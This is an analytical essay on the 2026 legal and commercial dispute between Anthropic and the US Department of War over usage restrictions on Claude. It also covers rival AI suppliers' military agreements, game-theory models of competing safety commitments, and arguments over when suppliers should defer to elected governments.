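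Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, under two statutes. Two days later, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

The government's lawyers admitted that Hegseth had no legal basis for the broadest of these penalties, a ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. They told Lin's court that contractors could keep using Claude for work that was not for the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a legal summary. Under the designation at issue in that court, contractors could even use Claude as a general tool to write software for a national security system.

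Officials also continued to deal with the company. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. According to press reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy the model.

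Lin suspended the penalties in her case on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing the challenge under the other statute, refused to suspend that designation. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that the designation still barred contractors from using Claude on defence contracts. Civilian agencies were free to use it.

### What Anthropic expected to lose

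Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $100 million a year. The company estimated that if all the penalties stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department. It expected its 2026 revenue to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the agreement's maximum annual value. Government contracts made up less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so most of the expected loss was probably in sales to private companies.

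Some of those companies reacted quickly. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner that was paying it millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

The estimate deserves some caution because Anthropic prepared it for a lawsuit in which it had to show that the penalties would harm it. The range of 50% to 100% also suggests a lot of guesswork. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had since risen, and that it still had its federal contracts. Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the penalties before most of that growth. The growth therefore shows only that Anthropic could keep growing while shut out of defence contracts, not that the estimate was wrong.

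In September, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the designation had already cost it billions in business. This is possible, since a fast-growing company can lose billions in sales and still report higher revenue. But outsiders can't easily check what customers would have bought otherwise.

### Two statutes, two rulings

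The two courts reached opposite results partly because the statutes define a supply chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
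| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the government by 2–1, September 25 |

Lin ruled that section 3252 covers secret acts such as hacking, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She reasoned that a supplier does not become an adversary by bargaining stubbornly, and that the department could simply have stopped buying Claude. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had not properly considered less intrusive measures. The department's rules also required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth announced the designation and while still negotiating with Anthropic.

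The government's explanation had also changed. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. After Anthropic presented evidence that it could not do this, the government argued that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin noted that any AI supplier could do the same, and that the department tests new versions before using them.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it due process by giving it no chance to respond before it acted. She rejected a claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in the other case, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when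 it keeps control over lawful military uses.

That uncertainty was central to the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The argument over the operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

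Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's reasoning that the definition in section 4713 "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good intentions were no defence. Anthropic said it had no remote off switch, but the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and the military can't keep using old versions forever. They held that even if the department should have given notice earlier, the error was harmless, because Anthropic later got a chance to respond and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

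The appeals court majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, the narrower statute, but its reading of section 4713 creates a problem for any supplier that restricts how its product is used. If the supplier builds the restriction into the product, the product will refuse some tasks, and the government can call that a risk. If the restriction is only in the contract, the supplier can't enforce it, but the government may still worry about how the supplier will respond to a use it objects to.

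Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", in a list with "sabotage", should cover only deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's honest enforcement of its terms. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right, the ruling will encourage companies to make concessions in advance. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, but this isn't evidence that any of them has changed a safety rule.

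On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal Lin's decision, so both rulings may still change.

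### Refusal or criticism?

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Lin considered different speech and concluded that the government punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing the department's position on military AI.

If the government was punishing Anthropic's refusal, any other supplier that keeps a restriction is in danger. A supplier that refuses quietly may be much safer if the government was instead punishing the publicity.

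Lin's evidence on the severity of the penalties is strong. The department had accepted the same two restrictions for about two years and first called them a security risk after the dispute reached the press. In his assessment, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", which would be unusual terms for a technical danger.

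But Hegseth made the threat two days before Amodei publicly refused, and Anthropic could have avoided the penalty by accepting the clause. This suggests that Anthropic would have been penalized for a private refusal too. Most likely, the refusal put Anthropic at risk and the publicity made the punishment harsher. The government's lawyers complicated this explanation by arguing that Anthropic could have tampered with Claude whatever the contract said. Lin took this as an admission that accepting the clause would not have saved the company. But that does not fit the offer Hegseth made in February, which Anthropic had to base its decision on.

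### Did low dependence make the refusal possible?

Anthropic earned little directly from the government, so the case looks like weak evidence about how dependence on a customer affects a company. A company that says it could lose billions of dollars can afford to give up $100 million a year. If Hegseth had threatened only to end the agreement, Anthropic's refusal would not have been surprising.

But he had also threatened Anthropic's sales to private customers, and the company knew this when it refused. Its low direct dependence on the government may have made refusing easier, but can't fully explain the refusal.

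Anthropic may have expected the courts to block the worst penalties, and Lin did so within a month. It may also have doubted that the department would give up a product it relied on. Giving way would also have hurt the company. Anthropic said that dropping the two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and some of its staff and customers presumably chose it for its position on safety. The statement is easier to believe because Anthropic had refused when it expected refusal to hurt its business, though companies often say such things in court. No public record shows how its executives weighed these factors.

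### What the concessions show

News coverage in February showed Anthropic refusing a powerful customer. The court record shows that it also agreed to drop most of its restrictions for that customer. The department appears to have had considerable power, in Emerson's sense, over Anthropic's terms, but not enough to remove the last two limits.

It is harder to decide whether these concessions compromised Anthropic's safety commitments. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than its commercial customers, which counts against the company. But a ban on offensive cyber operations makes more sense for an unknown customer than for a military command that conducts them legally. Anthropic also allowed some of these uses before the dispute over the clause, perhaps because it wanted the military's business, agreed with the military's aims, or both.

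The restrictions Anthropic gave up during the negotiations look more like compromises, because it agreed to drop them after the department demanded that it remove every restriction. Amodei gave detailed technical reasons for keeping two limits, but Lin's account does not list the others or give Anthropic's reasons for dropping them. Dropping them was a justified revision if Anthropic's tests had shown that Claude was safe for those uses, but if Anthropic cared less about these restrictions, it may have given them up to save the two it valued most. Since the two sides never announced a deal, some of these changes may never have taken effect.

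A company can therefore keep its best-known commitments under pressure while giving up others that few people know about. Without the lawsuits, the public would probably have known much more about Anthropic's refusal than about its concessions. The refusal was also less final than it seemed in February. Both sides were still exchanging drafts a week later, and it is unclear which side had changed its position.

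### Whether the refusal made anyone safer

The case most clearly supports the premise that the customer wanted the commitment weakened, since Hegseth made the demand in a general policy and then in an ultimatum. It is of very little use for judging harm, because there is no public evidence that the military used Claude for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare, or that the restrictions Anthropic gave up were preventing anything dangerous.

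Keeping the two limits may not have prevented much harm either. Anthropic could not have checked whether the department obeyed them, and by refusing to remove them it lost most of its influence over how the department used AI. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department at the height of the dispute. If Claude was too unreliable to choose targets, the refusal at least kept one unsuitable model out of that role, but the department could still try a competitor's model.

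## What happens when rival AI developers accept the terms

According to Gates (2026), in *Legal Report*, within hours after Hegseth announced that he was excluding Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Defense Department's classified network. A customer loses little when a supplier refuses to drop a safety rule if another company will sell a similar product without it.

A company's refusal is weaker when the customer can switch to a rival. The customer's threat to leave is more believable, because leaving is easier. The company may also value its own rule less, because refusing does little to prevent a harm if a rival's product will be used to cause it anyway.

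### A game with two suppliers

Suppose two AI developers, Ashby and Birch, sell to one defence ministry, whose business is worth $100 million in profit. Both forbid the ministry to use their models for mass surveillance, and the ministry wants them to drop the rule. If both companies keep the rule, or both drop it, they split the business equally. If only one drops it, that company gets all the business. Each company also values preventing the surveillance at $40 million, but the ministry can do it with either model, so both companies must keep the rule to prevent it.

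| Payoffs in $ millions | Birch keeps the rule | Birch drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby keeps the rule | Ashby 90, Birch 90 | Ashby 0, Birch 100 |
| Ashby drops it | Ashby 100, Birch 0 | Ashby 50, Birch 50 |

Ashby and Birch are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by dropping the rule whatever the other does. Ashby gets 100 instead of 90 if Birch keeps the rule, and 50 instead of 0 if Birch drops it. Birch is in the same position, so both drop the rule and get 50 each, although each would get 90 if both kept it.

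If preventing the surveillance is worth $80 million to each company, each gets $130 million when both keep the rule, and neither gains by being the only one to drop it. But Ashby would still drop the rule if it expected Birch to do so. Ashby should keep it only if it thinks there is more than a 62.5% chance that Birch will too. If the ministry would also do $70 million of damage to a company that held out alone, Ashby would need to be more than 80% sure. Two companies that care a lot about a rule can therefore both abandon it because each has misjudged the other, and the ministry can encourage this by telling each that the other is about to sign.

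The more rivals a company has, the more likely it is that at least one will accept the terms. If Ashby had seven rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all seven would refuse would be only about 48%.

The result changes if a company objects to taking part, not only to the outcome. Suppose Ashby would give up $60 million to avoid supplying the surveillance, even if Birch supplied it instead. Ashby would then refuse regardless of what Birch did, because it would gain at most $50 million by dropping the rule after Birch had dropped it.

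The game also assumes the two products are interchangeable. But in February 2026 Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified systems, and defence officials admitted that replacing it would be very difficult, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

### The search for other suppliers

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, accepted first. Axios reported the agreement on February 23, the day before Hegseth met Amodei, and did not mention any limit xAI had tried to keep. The department was also speeding up its talks with Google and OpenAI, and officials insisted both would have to accept "all lawful purposes". One source said OpenAI was "not close to getting a deal", but it reached one four days later.

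Hegseth cited these alternatives in the meeting, telling Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department, according to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

On May 1 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department said it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", a sensible aim for any buyer. But having more suppliers also made it easier for the department to do without one that refused its terms.

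In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited a press report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give way. She asked whether the department had offered any of the eight companies terms it had not offered Anthropic. She also complained that the department had given Congress almost no details of the contracts.

Probably fewer companies gave up a safety rule than accepted the terms. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, Amazon and Oracle mostly provide computing services, and Reflection had not publicly released a model. The OpenAI and Google cases are more informative because both companies had published limits on military work.

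### OpenAI's three limits

In January 2024, two years before Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" clauses, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or injure people, and said that some national security work was compatible with its mission.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out three uses of the company's models: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The department can reach the models only through the cloud, OpenAI controls the safety systems around them, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. If these arrangements work as OpenAI describes, the company can check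 how the department uses its models, which Anthropic could not do.

The published contract terms are weaker than the three limits suggest. They allow the models to be used for "all lawful purposes" and bar them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. No law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren points out, and its own policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the department could not escape the limit by relaxing them. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. But a model in a data centre might still choose targets for a networked weapon.

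The original terms on surveillance had a similar gap. They forbade "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but tied the ban to existing law. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports legal experts' view that agencies can lawfully buy Americans' data from brokers and analyse it with AI, and that this would amount to mass surveillance.

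On March 2, three days after reaching the agreement, OpenAI and the department added a clause forbidding intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service without a new agreement. The clause seems to forbid something the law allows, so the department was apparently willing to accept at least one limit beyond the law. But it covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so it might allow the department to use information about Americans that it collects while monitoring someone else.

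The court's order describes a leaked memo in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater". Amodei was criticising a competitor on the day it took his company's place, so this isn't a neutral assessment. But OpenAI has published only part of the contract, so outsiders can't check whether other terms undermine the limits.

OpenAI's account of its motives doesn't fully fit the game. The company had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits, and it says it asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer and to settle its dispute with Anthropic. Yet it signed when doing so most weakened Anthropic's position. Nolan reports that Altman later apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic".

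### Google's return to military work

Google had once refused this kind of business. In 2018 it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and help select targets, after thousands of employees signed a petition against the company's involvement and several resigned. Google then promised not to develop weapons, certain surveillance systems or technologies that undermine human rights, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025).

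The Boston Globe's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* reports that on February 4, 2025, Google removed the whole passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" from its principles. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should work together.

Google signed a classified agreement on April 27, 2026 that lets the department use its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract isn't public, but press reports and lawyers' comments allow a rough comparison with OpenAI's.

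| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | The models "shall not be intentionally used" for it | The models are "not intended for" mass surveillance and "should not be used for" it |
| Autonomous weapons | Forbidden where law or department policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety systems | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google adjusts them at the government's request |

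Experts told Nolan that the phrase "should not" imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract gave some guarantee against certain kinds of surveillance, and that Google's gave none. He also concluded that Google must remove any technical safeguard that prevents the government from doing something lawful. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) likewise describes Google's terms as reportedly more permissive. Google told Axios that it still believed nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

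After an internal ethics review, Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm*. It kept a limit on what its own engineers would build but gave up most of its control over how the customer could use a general-purpose model. When rivals don't share a company's limits, the first kind is easier to keep than the second, because the company can control its own engineers' work even if it can't stop another company from building the drones.

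### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. The next month Microsoft cut off some services to the unit.

Microsoft had not found the problem itself. In May, after interviewing dozens of employees and hiring an outside firm, Microsoft (2025) had said it had no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. The Guardian's report led it to open a second review with the law firm Covington & Burling. The reviewers looked only at Microsoft's business records, because the company would not read a customer's data. Smith (2025), the company's president, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the Guardian's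 sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

Microsoft was also under other pressure to act. Protesters occupied Smith's office in August, and some investors objected to the company's work for the Israeli military. Microsoft had legal reasons too, because the unit had stored the recordings in the Netherlands, where European law applied.

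Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel, and many of its other agreements with the defence ministry, including Office and Windows licences, stayed in force. A shareholder proposal to assess its human rights checks failed in December. In June 2026 the company finished its review and announced stricter checks on deals with security agencies, along with an anonymous channel for staff to report concerns, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026).

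This is good evidence that a large company will sometimes enforce a usage restriction against a military customer, but weaker evidence that enforcement prevents harm. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment. The ministry has since shifted much of its other computing to Amazon and Google, and reportedly wants a smaller contract with Microsoft.

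Microsoft also risked little by offending the Israeli defence ministry, because it sells to businesses and governments all over the world and the ministry can't do much to its sales elsewhere. The US government can do far more to hurt its sales. In May 2026 Microsoft was one of the eight companies that agreed to "lawful operational use" by the US military. The terms are secret, so it is unclear whether Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance applies. Even if it does, a leak from a classified American network would be harder to obtain and publish than the one that exposed Unit 8200.

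### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, the same month as Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic weakened a different safety commitment. Earlier versions of its safety framework committed the company to pausing the development or release of any model whose safeguards were not good enough for its abilities. Version 3 dropped the promise to do this unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

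No customer is known to have asked for this change. Hegseth's demand was about what the military could do with Claude, and the court's account of the negotiations doesn't mention pauses. Someone who knew only the dates might still have blamed the Pentagon for the change.

Anthropic reasoned like a supplier in the two-supplier game, except that the companies were competing to develop models rather than to win one customer's contract. A pause does much less for safety if nobody else pauses. Anthropic would also have lost sales to all its customers, so it had a commercial motive not to pause as well as the one it gave.

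Anthropic kept two limits even though a powerful customer was threatening to punish it for them, but gave up a commitment to pause that no customer had opposed. One possible reason is that the two limits kept its own model out of uses it considered unsafe, whatever its rivals did, while a pause was mainly meant to affect how the technology developed. If so, competition most threatens commitments that work only when other companies share them.

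### What employee protest changed

Google's employees made the company leave Project Maven in 2018, but they failed to stop the classified agreement in 2026. More than 560 of them published a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai on the day Google signed the agreement. The letter later had about 1,000 signatures, according to a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to *Google's Gemini AI cleared for classified Pentagon operations*. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. Alex Turner, another DeepMind researcher, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal.

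A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power. She also said Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made it harder to organise. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the agreement because Google had never clearly announced it.

Employees who protest also have a weaker case when rivals accept the terms. In 2018 they could hope that the Pentagon would struggle without Google's engineers. By April 2026 Google's managers could reply that OpenAI and xAI had already signed, and that Anthropic's experience showed the legal and business risks of refusing. Maven continued despite the employees' victory in 2018, and the US military used it in its war against Iran, with Palantir as the supplier.

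Protest had more effect at OpenAI, where it coincided with a loss of customers. At least one senior employee resigned, and Gates reports that at least 1.5 million users stopped using ChatGPT. Within days the company had added the clause on surveillance. Microsoft employees had protested for months before the Guardian's report, but the company cut off Unit 8200 only after journalists produced specific evidence that the unit was breaking the rules. In both cases it is hard to say how much the employees achieved on their own. Employees seem most likely to succeed when customers, investors or the press want the same thing.

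### Other explanations for the changes

Direct income from the Pentagon explains very little of this. In 2025 the department gave OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each, the same maximum as Anthropic's. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so the full $200 million would have been less than 0.1% of a year's revenue. If dependence influenced Google, it was probably through the prospect of future contracts or the damage the government could do to its other business.

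Competition fits the order of events better. xAI's agreement made it easier for the department to exclude Anthropic, OpenAI's made it easier still, and by the time Google signed, the department would have lost little if Google had refused. Google's terms also seem looser than OpenAI's, as we would expect if each new agreement weakened the next company's bargaining position. But two partly secret contracts are not enough to establish a trend.

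The companies say they changed their minds about national security. OpenAI wrote that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries are adopting the technology, and Google's executives made a similar argument about democracies. These beliefs may be sincere, and OpenAI removed its military ban without any known demand from an official. But these beliefs don't explain every change. Google removed a promise not to build surveillance systems that violate international norms, and a company can keep that promise while believing that democracies should lead in AI.

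New leadership is an unlikely explanation at Google, since Pichai announced the promises in 2018 and was still chief executive when the company dropped them. It is more plausible at OpenAI, which replaced most of its board in November 2023, two months before it removed the military ban, though no direct evidence shows that the new directors wanted the change.

Google revised its principles a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, as Fortune (2025) noted. Political alignment may therefore have played a part, though it can't explain OpenAI's change in 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Political alignment is also hard to separate from dependence. The Justice Department was pursuing two antitrust cases against Google at the time, so the company had reasons to want good relations with the new administration whatever its executives thought of Trump.

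Checking whether a change also benefited other customers helps a little in judging why a company made it. Google's 2025 revision removed a promise that covered its work for all customers, which fits a general change of policy. Its reported agreement in 2026 to adjust safety settings at the government's request was a concession to one customer, made two months after the government punished a competitor for refusing. The second change looks much more like a response to the government's power, though Google has not published its reasons for accepting the term.

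## When giving way to a government may be right

Nobody elected the managers who write a supplier's safety rules. If one of those rules would stop an elected government from doing something lawful, perhaps the supplier should give way, even if its concerns are sincere.

The argument for giving way is that elected governments answer to voters for how they use force, while private firms do not. A supplier's restrictions can also hinder soldiers in an emergency. Limits on lawful military action should therefore come from the law, not from a company's terms of sale. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* of March 2026, Judge Lin called the matter a public policy question that was not for her court to answer.

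### Who answers for the use of force

When Hegseth excluded Anthropic, he wrote in a post quoted by the Northern District of California court that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the future of the armed forces. Thayer argued more carefully that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but can't expect to become part of military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations".

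The best independent argument for giving way comes from Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor who later supported Anthropic in court. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein points out that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose its missions. Rozenshtein also asks readers who side with Anthropic to imagine a different president in 2029 and an xAI that refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many of those readers would want that president to be able to drop xAI.

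One reply is that a seller may decline to sell, which Rozenshtein and Thayer both accept. Anthropic accepts that the department may buy from someone else. The disagreement is about selling with conditions. A government that signs a contract with a usage restriction has used its authority, because it could have refused to sign. If the Pentagon had knowingly bought a cheaper jet on condition that it flew only over the sea, few people would accuse the manufacturer of seizing power.

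O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argues that a company takes on responsibilities once the military has come to rely on it. This argument has some merit, because a military that has built its systems around one product can't stop using it immediately, so the supplier's conditions restrict it more than they did when it signed. But the argument applies more strongly to a supplier that adds a condition later. Anthropic's two limits had always been in its terms for the military, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch away from its product.

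### Restrictions in an emergency

If a commander has to phone a company for an exception, the answer may come too late. The government's lawyer, James Harlow, told Lin in July that AI also makes hidden restrictions more likely, as Parloff (2026) reported in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. The military can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification, but it can't inspect a large AI model that way. Lin asked whether a shipment of drones could also contain a hidden component that made them self-destruct.

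In *Is Claude Too Woke For War?*, Uren (2026) has some sympathy with the Pentagon, because the general principles Anthropic trains into Claude include prohibitions on harming others, which an army can't follow. Anthropic has said those principles don't apply to its special-purpose models.

A restriction can also protect soldiers if the product is unreliable, and the maker may know best where it fails. Amodei told the Defense Department in January that Anthropic based the limits on its understanding of how its models behave and was not questioning the military's expertise. Developers see a model fail at thousands of tasks that no military has tried. But the military knows far more about the conditions in which it will use the model, and the department runs its own tests.

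Soldiers are probably in more danger from a restriction they don't know about than from one they have planned for. A diver who knows the radio won't work underwater, for example, can arrange hand signals beforehand. The emergency argument is therefore a strong reason for suppliers to disclose every limit before delivery, but a weaker one for removing them all.

### Whether "lawful" is enough

Uren reports that Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, called Anthropic's position "undemocratic". Michael's argument was that Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies comply, so no company should add policies of its own. Rozenshtein adds that a company's limits bind the government only until it finds another supplier, whereas a statute would still apply after a change of supplier or president.

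However, Congress had not told suppliers to accept "any lawful use" either. That policy came from Hegseth's memorandum. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) says that Congress has required agencies for over thirty years to buy commercial products where practicable, and that these purchases traditionally use the seller's ordinary terms. The brief represents companies that want to keep those terms. Still, it is hard to see a supplier's conditions as an affront to Congress when Congress has encouraged agencies to buy this way.

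The law can also lag behind a technology. Rozenshtein notes that surveillance law was written long before AI could monitor millions of people at once, so "lawful" now covers much more than it used to. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, sought to brief the appeals court on how much data the department and other agencies collect and on the dangers of applying AI to it. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes new safeguards for military AI that members of Congress proposed this year, so the law may yet catch up.

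A gap in the law doesn't automatically give a company the right to fill it. Legislators may have left an activity legal on purpose, and Rozenshtein suggests that some autonomous weapons might reduce casualties among soldiers and civilians. A supplier has a better case for a temporary restriction that it promises to reconsider once the legislature has debated the question. Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026) similarly argues that safeguards built into a product can't replace the legal reviews that states must carry out on new weapons, but can add further precaution.

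Secrecy weakens the argument further, because voters can't hold a government responsible for something they never hear about. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that under an "any lawful use" clause the government is the first and often the only party to interpret the law at the moment of use. A contractor that disagrees may wait months or years for a ruling, and the usual remedy in federal contracting is money. But the supplier still isn't a good substitute for public oversight, since Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and voters can't remove its executives. Secrecy is a better reason to give judges and congressional committees access to classified programmes than to rely on suppliers.

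### Three kinds of objection

A supplier may believe that its product is unsafe for a particular use, that the use is wrong, or that the government should have a different policy. How far the supplier should defer to the government's authority depends on which of these it believes.

| The supplier's objection | What would end it | What the customer can override |
|---|---|---|
| "Our product isn't safe for this" | A repair, or convincing tests | It can accept the risk, but can't order the supplier to believe the product is safe |
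| "We won't take part in this" | Letting the supplier withdraw | It can go ahead without the supplier |
| "Nobody should do this" | A change of policy | It can reject the supplier's view, as it can any citizen's |

Anthropic made all three kinds of objection. Amodei doubted that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a safety objection that better models might one day resolve. His complaint that surveillance law was out of date was a policy objection. The company also made a moral objection, saying that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". In a January essay, Amodei argued for firm limits on how all democracies use AI.

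Publishing an essay is an ordinary way to influence policy. A company goes further if it uses an army's dependence on its product to get a policy it couldn't win by argument. One sign is that the company would still be dissatisfied if the government switched to a competitor. Amodei's offers to help the department switch suggest that Anthropic mainly wanted to keep its own model out of the two uses.

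The Pentagon seems to draw a similar line. Tillipman reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the Pentagon would listen to their technical expertise but did not want their opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. Both sides can blur the line. A company with a moral objection may say its product is "not ready", which sounds less political, and a government can dismiss an inconvenient test result as ideology.

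A safety finding is a reason to warn the customer and to refuse to certify the product, but it doesn't by itself justify refusing to sell to a customer that understands and accepts the risk. A supplier that still refuses is making a moral objection. That objection may be a very good one, for example that the product would probably kill the wrong people.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a company called Hollin makes fuses for artillery shells. Its tests show that below −20°C, about one fuse in 2,000 explodes while the shell is still in the gun. The army expects to fire 10,000 shells this winter, so about five guns will blow up. The army may decide that this is better than losing a town, and Hollin has no right to make that choice for it.

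But an order from the army can't make the fuses safer. If it threatens to cancel the contract unless Hollin certifies them down to −30°C, and Hollin signs, gun crews will stand beside the guns without knowing the danger. Hollin should sell the fuses with the warning and refuse to sign the certificate. The warning also has to reach whoever makes the final decision, which did not happen with Thiokol's objections before the Challenger launch.

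Now suppose Tarn makes field radios, which work perfectly. An elected parliament votes for a war that Tarn's owners consider unjust, and Tarn refuses to sell the army more radios. Parliament had the authority to start the war, but that doesn't oblige every company to help fight it. If nine other firms make similar radios, the army loses very little. Tarn should deliver the radios it has already sold, and the army can place its next order with another firm.

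If Tarn is the only manufacturer, its refusal could decide a battle, and the government has a much stronger case for compelling it to sell. The government should use a law that sets conditions and lets Tarn go to court, because threatening to ruin Tarn's civilian business would avoid both the conditions and the court. If Tarn offered to sell the radios only after the government opened peace talks, it would be trying to control policy, and the government would be right to refuse.

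Tarn might also decide that parliament has the right to settle the question, and sell the radios after all. This wouldn't be a compromise in the sense used here, because Tarn would not be acting out of fear of the consequences of refusing. Any company that gives in can claim this motive, but the claim is more believable if Tarn would have deferred with no contract at stake, and if it defers equally to governments its owners voted against.

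The last company, Quill, runs a navigation service that guides army trucks through minefields. Its contract forbids use in offensive operations. One night Quill's staff see trucks following an attack, decide that the army has broken the contract, and switch the service off. The government's case is strongest here, because switching the service off endangers the drivers even if Quill has read the contract correctly. Quill may also have misunderstood the operation, since the trucks could be collecting the wounded. Quill should complain, and if that fails, end the contract with enough notice for the army to find another service.

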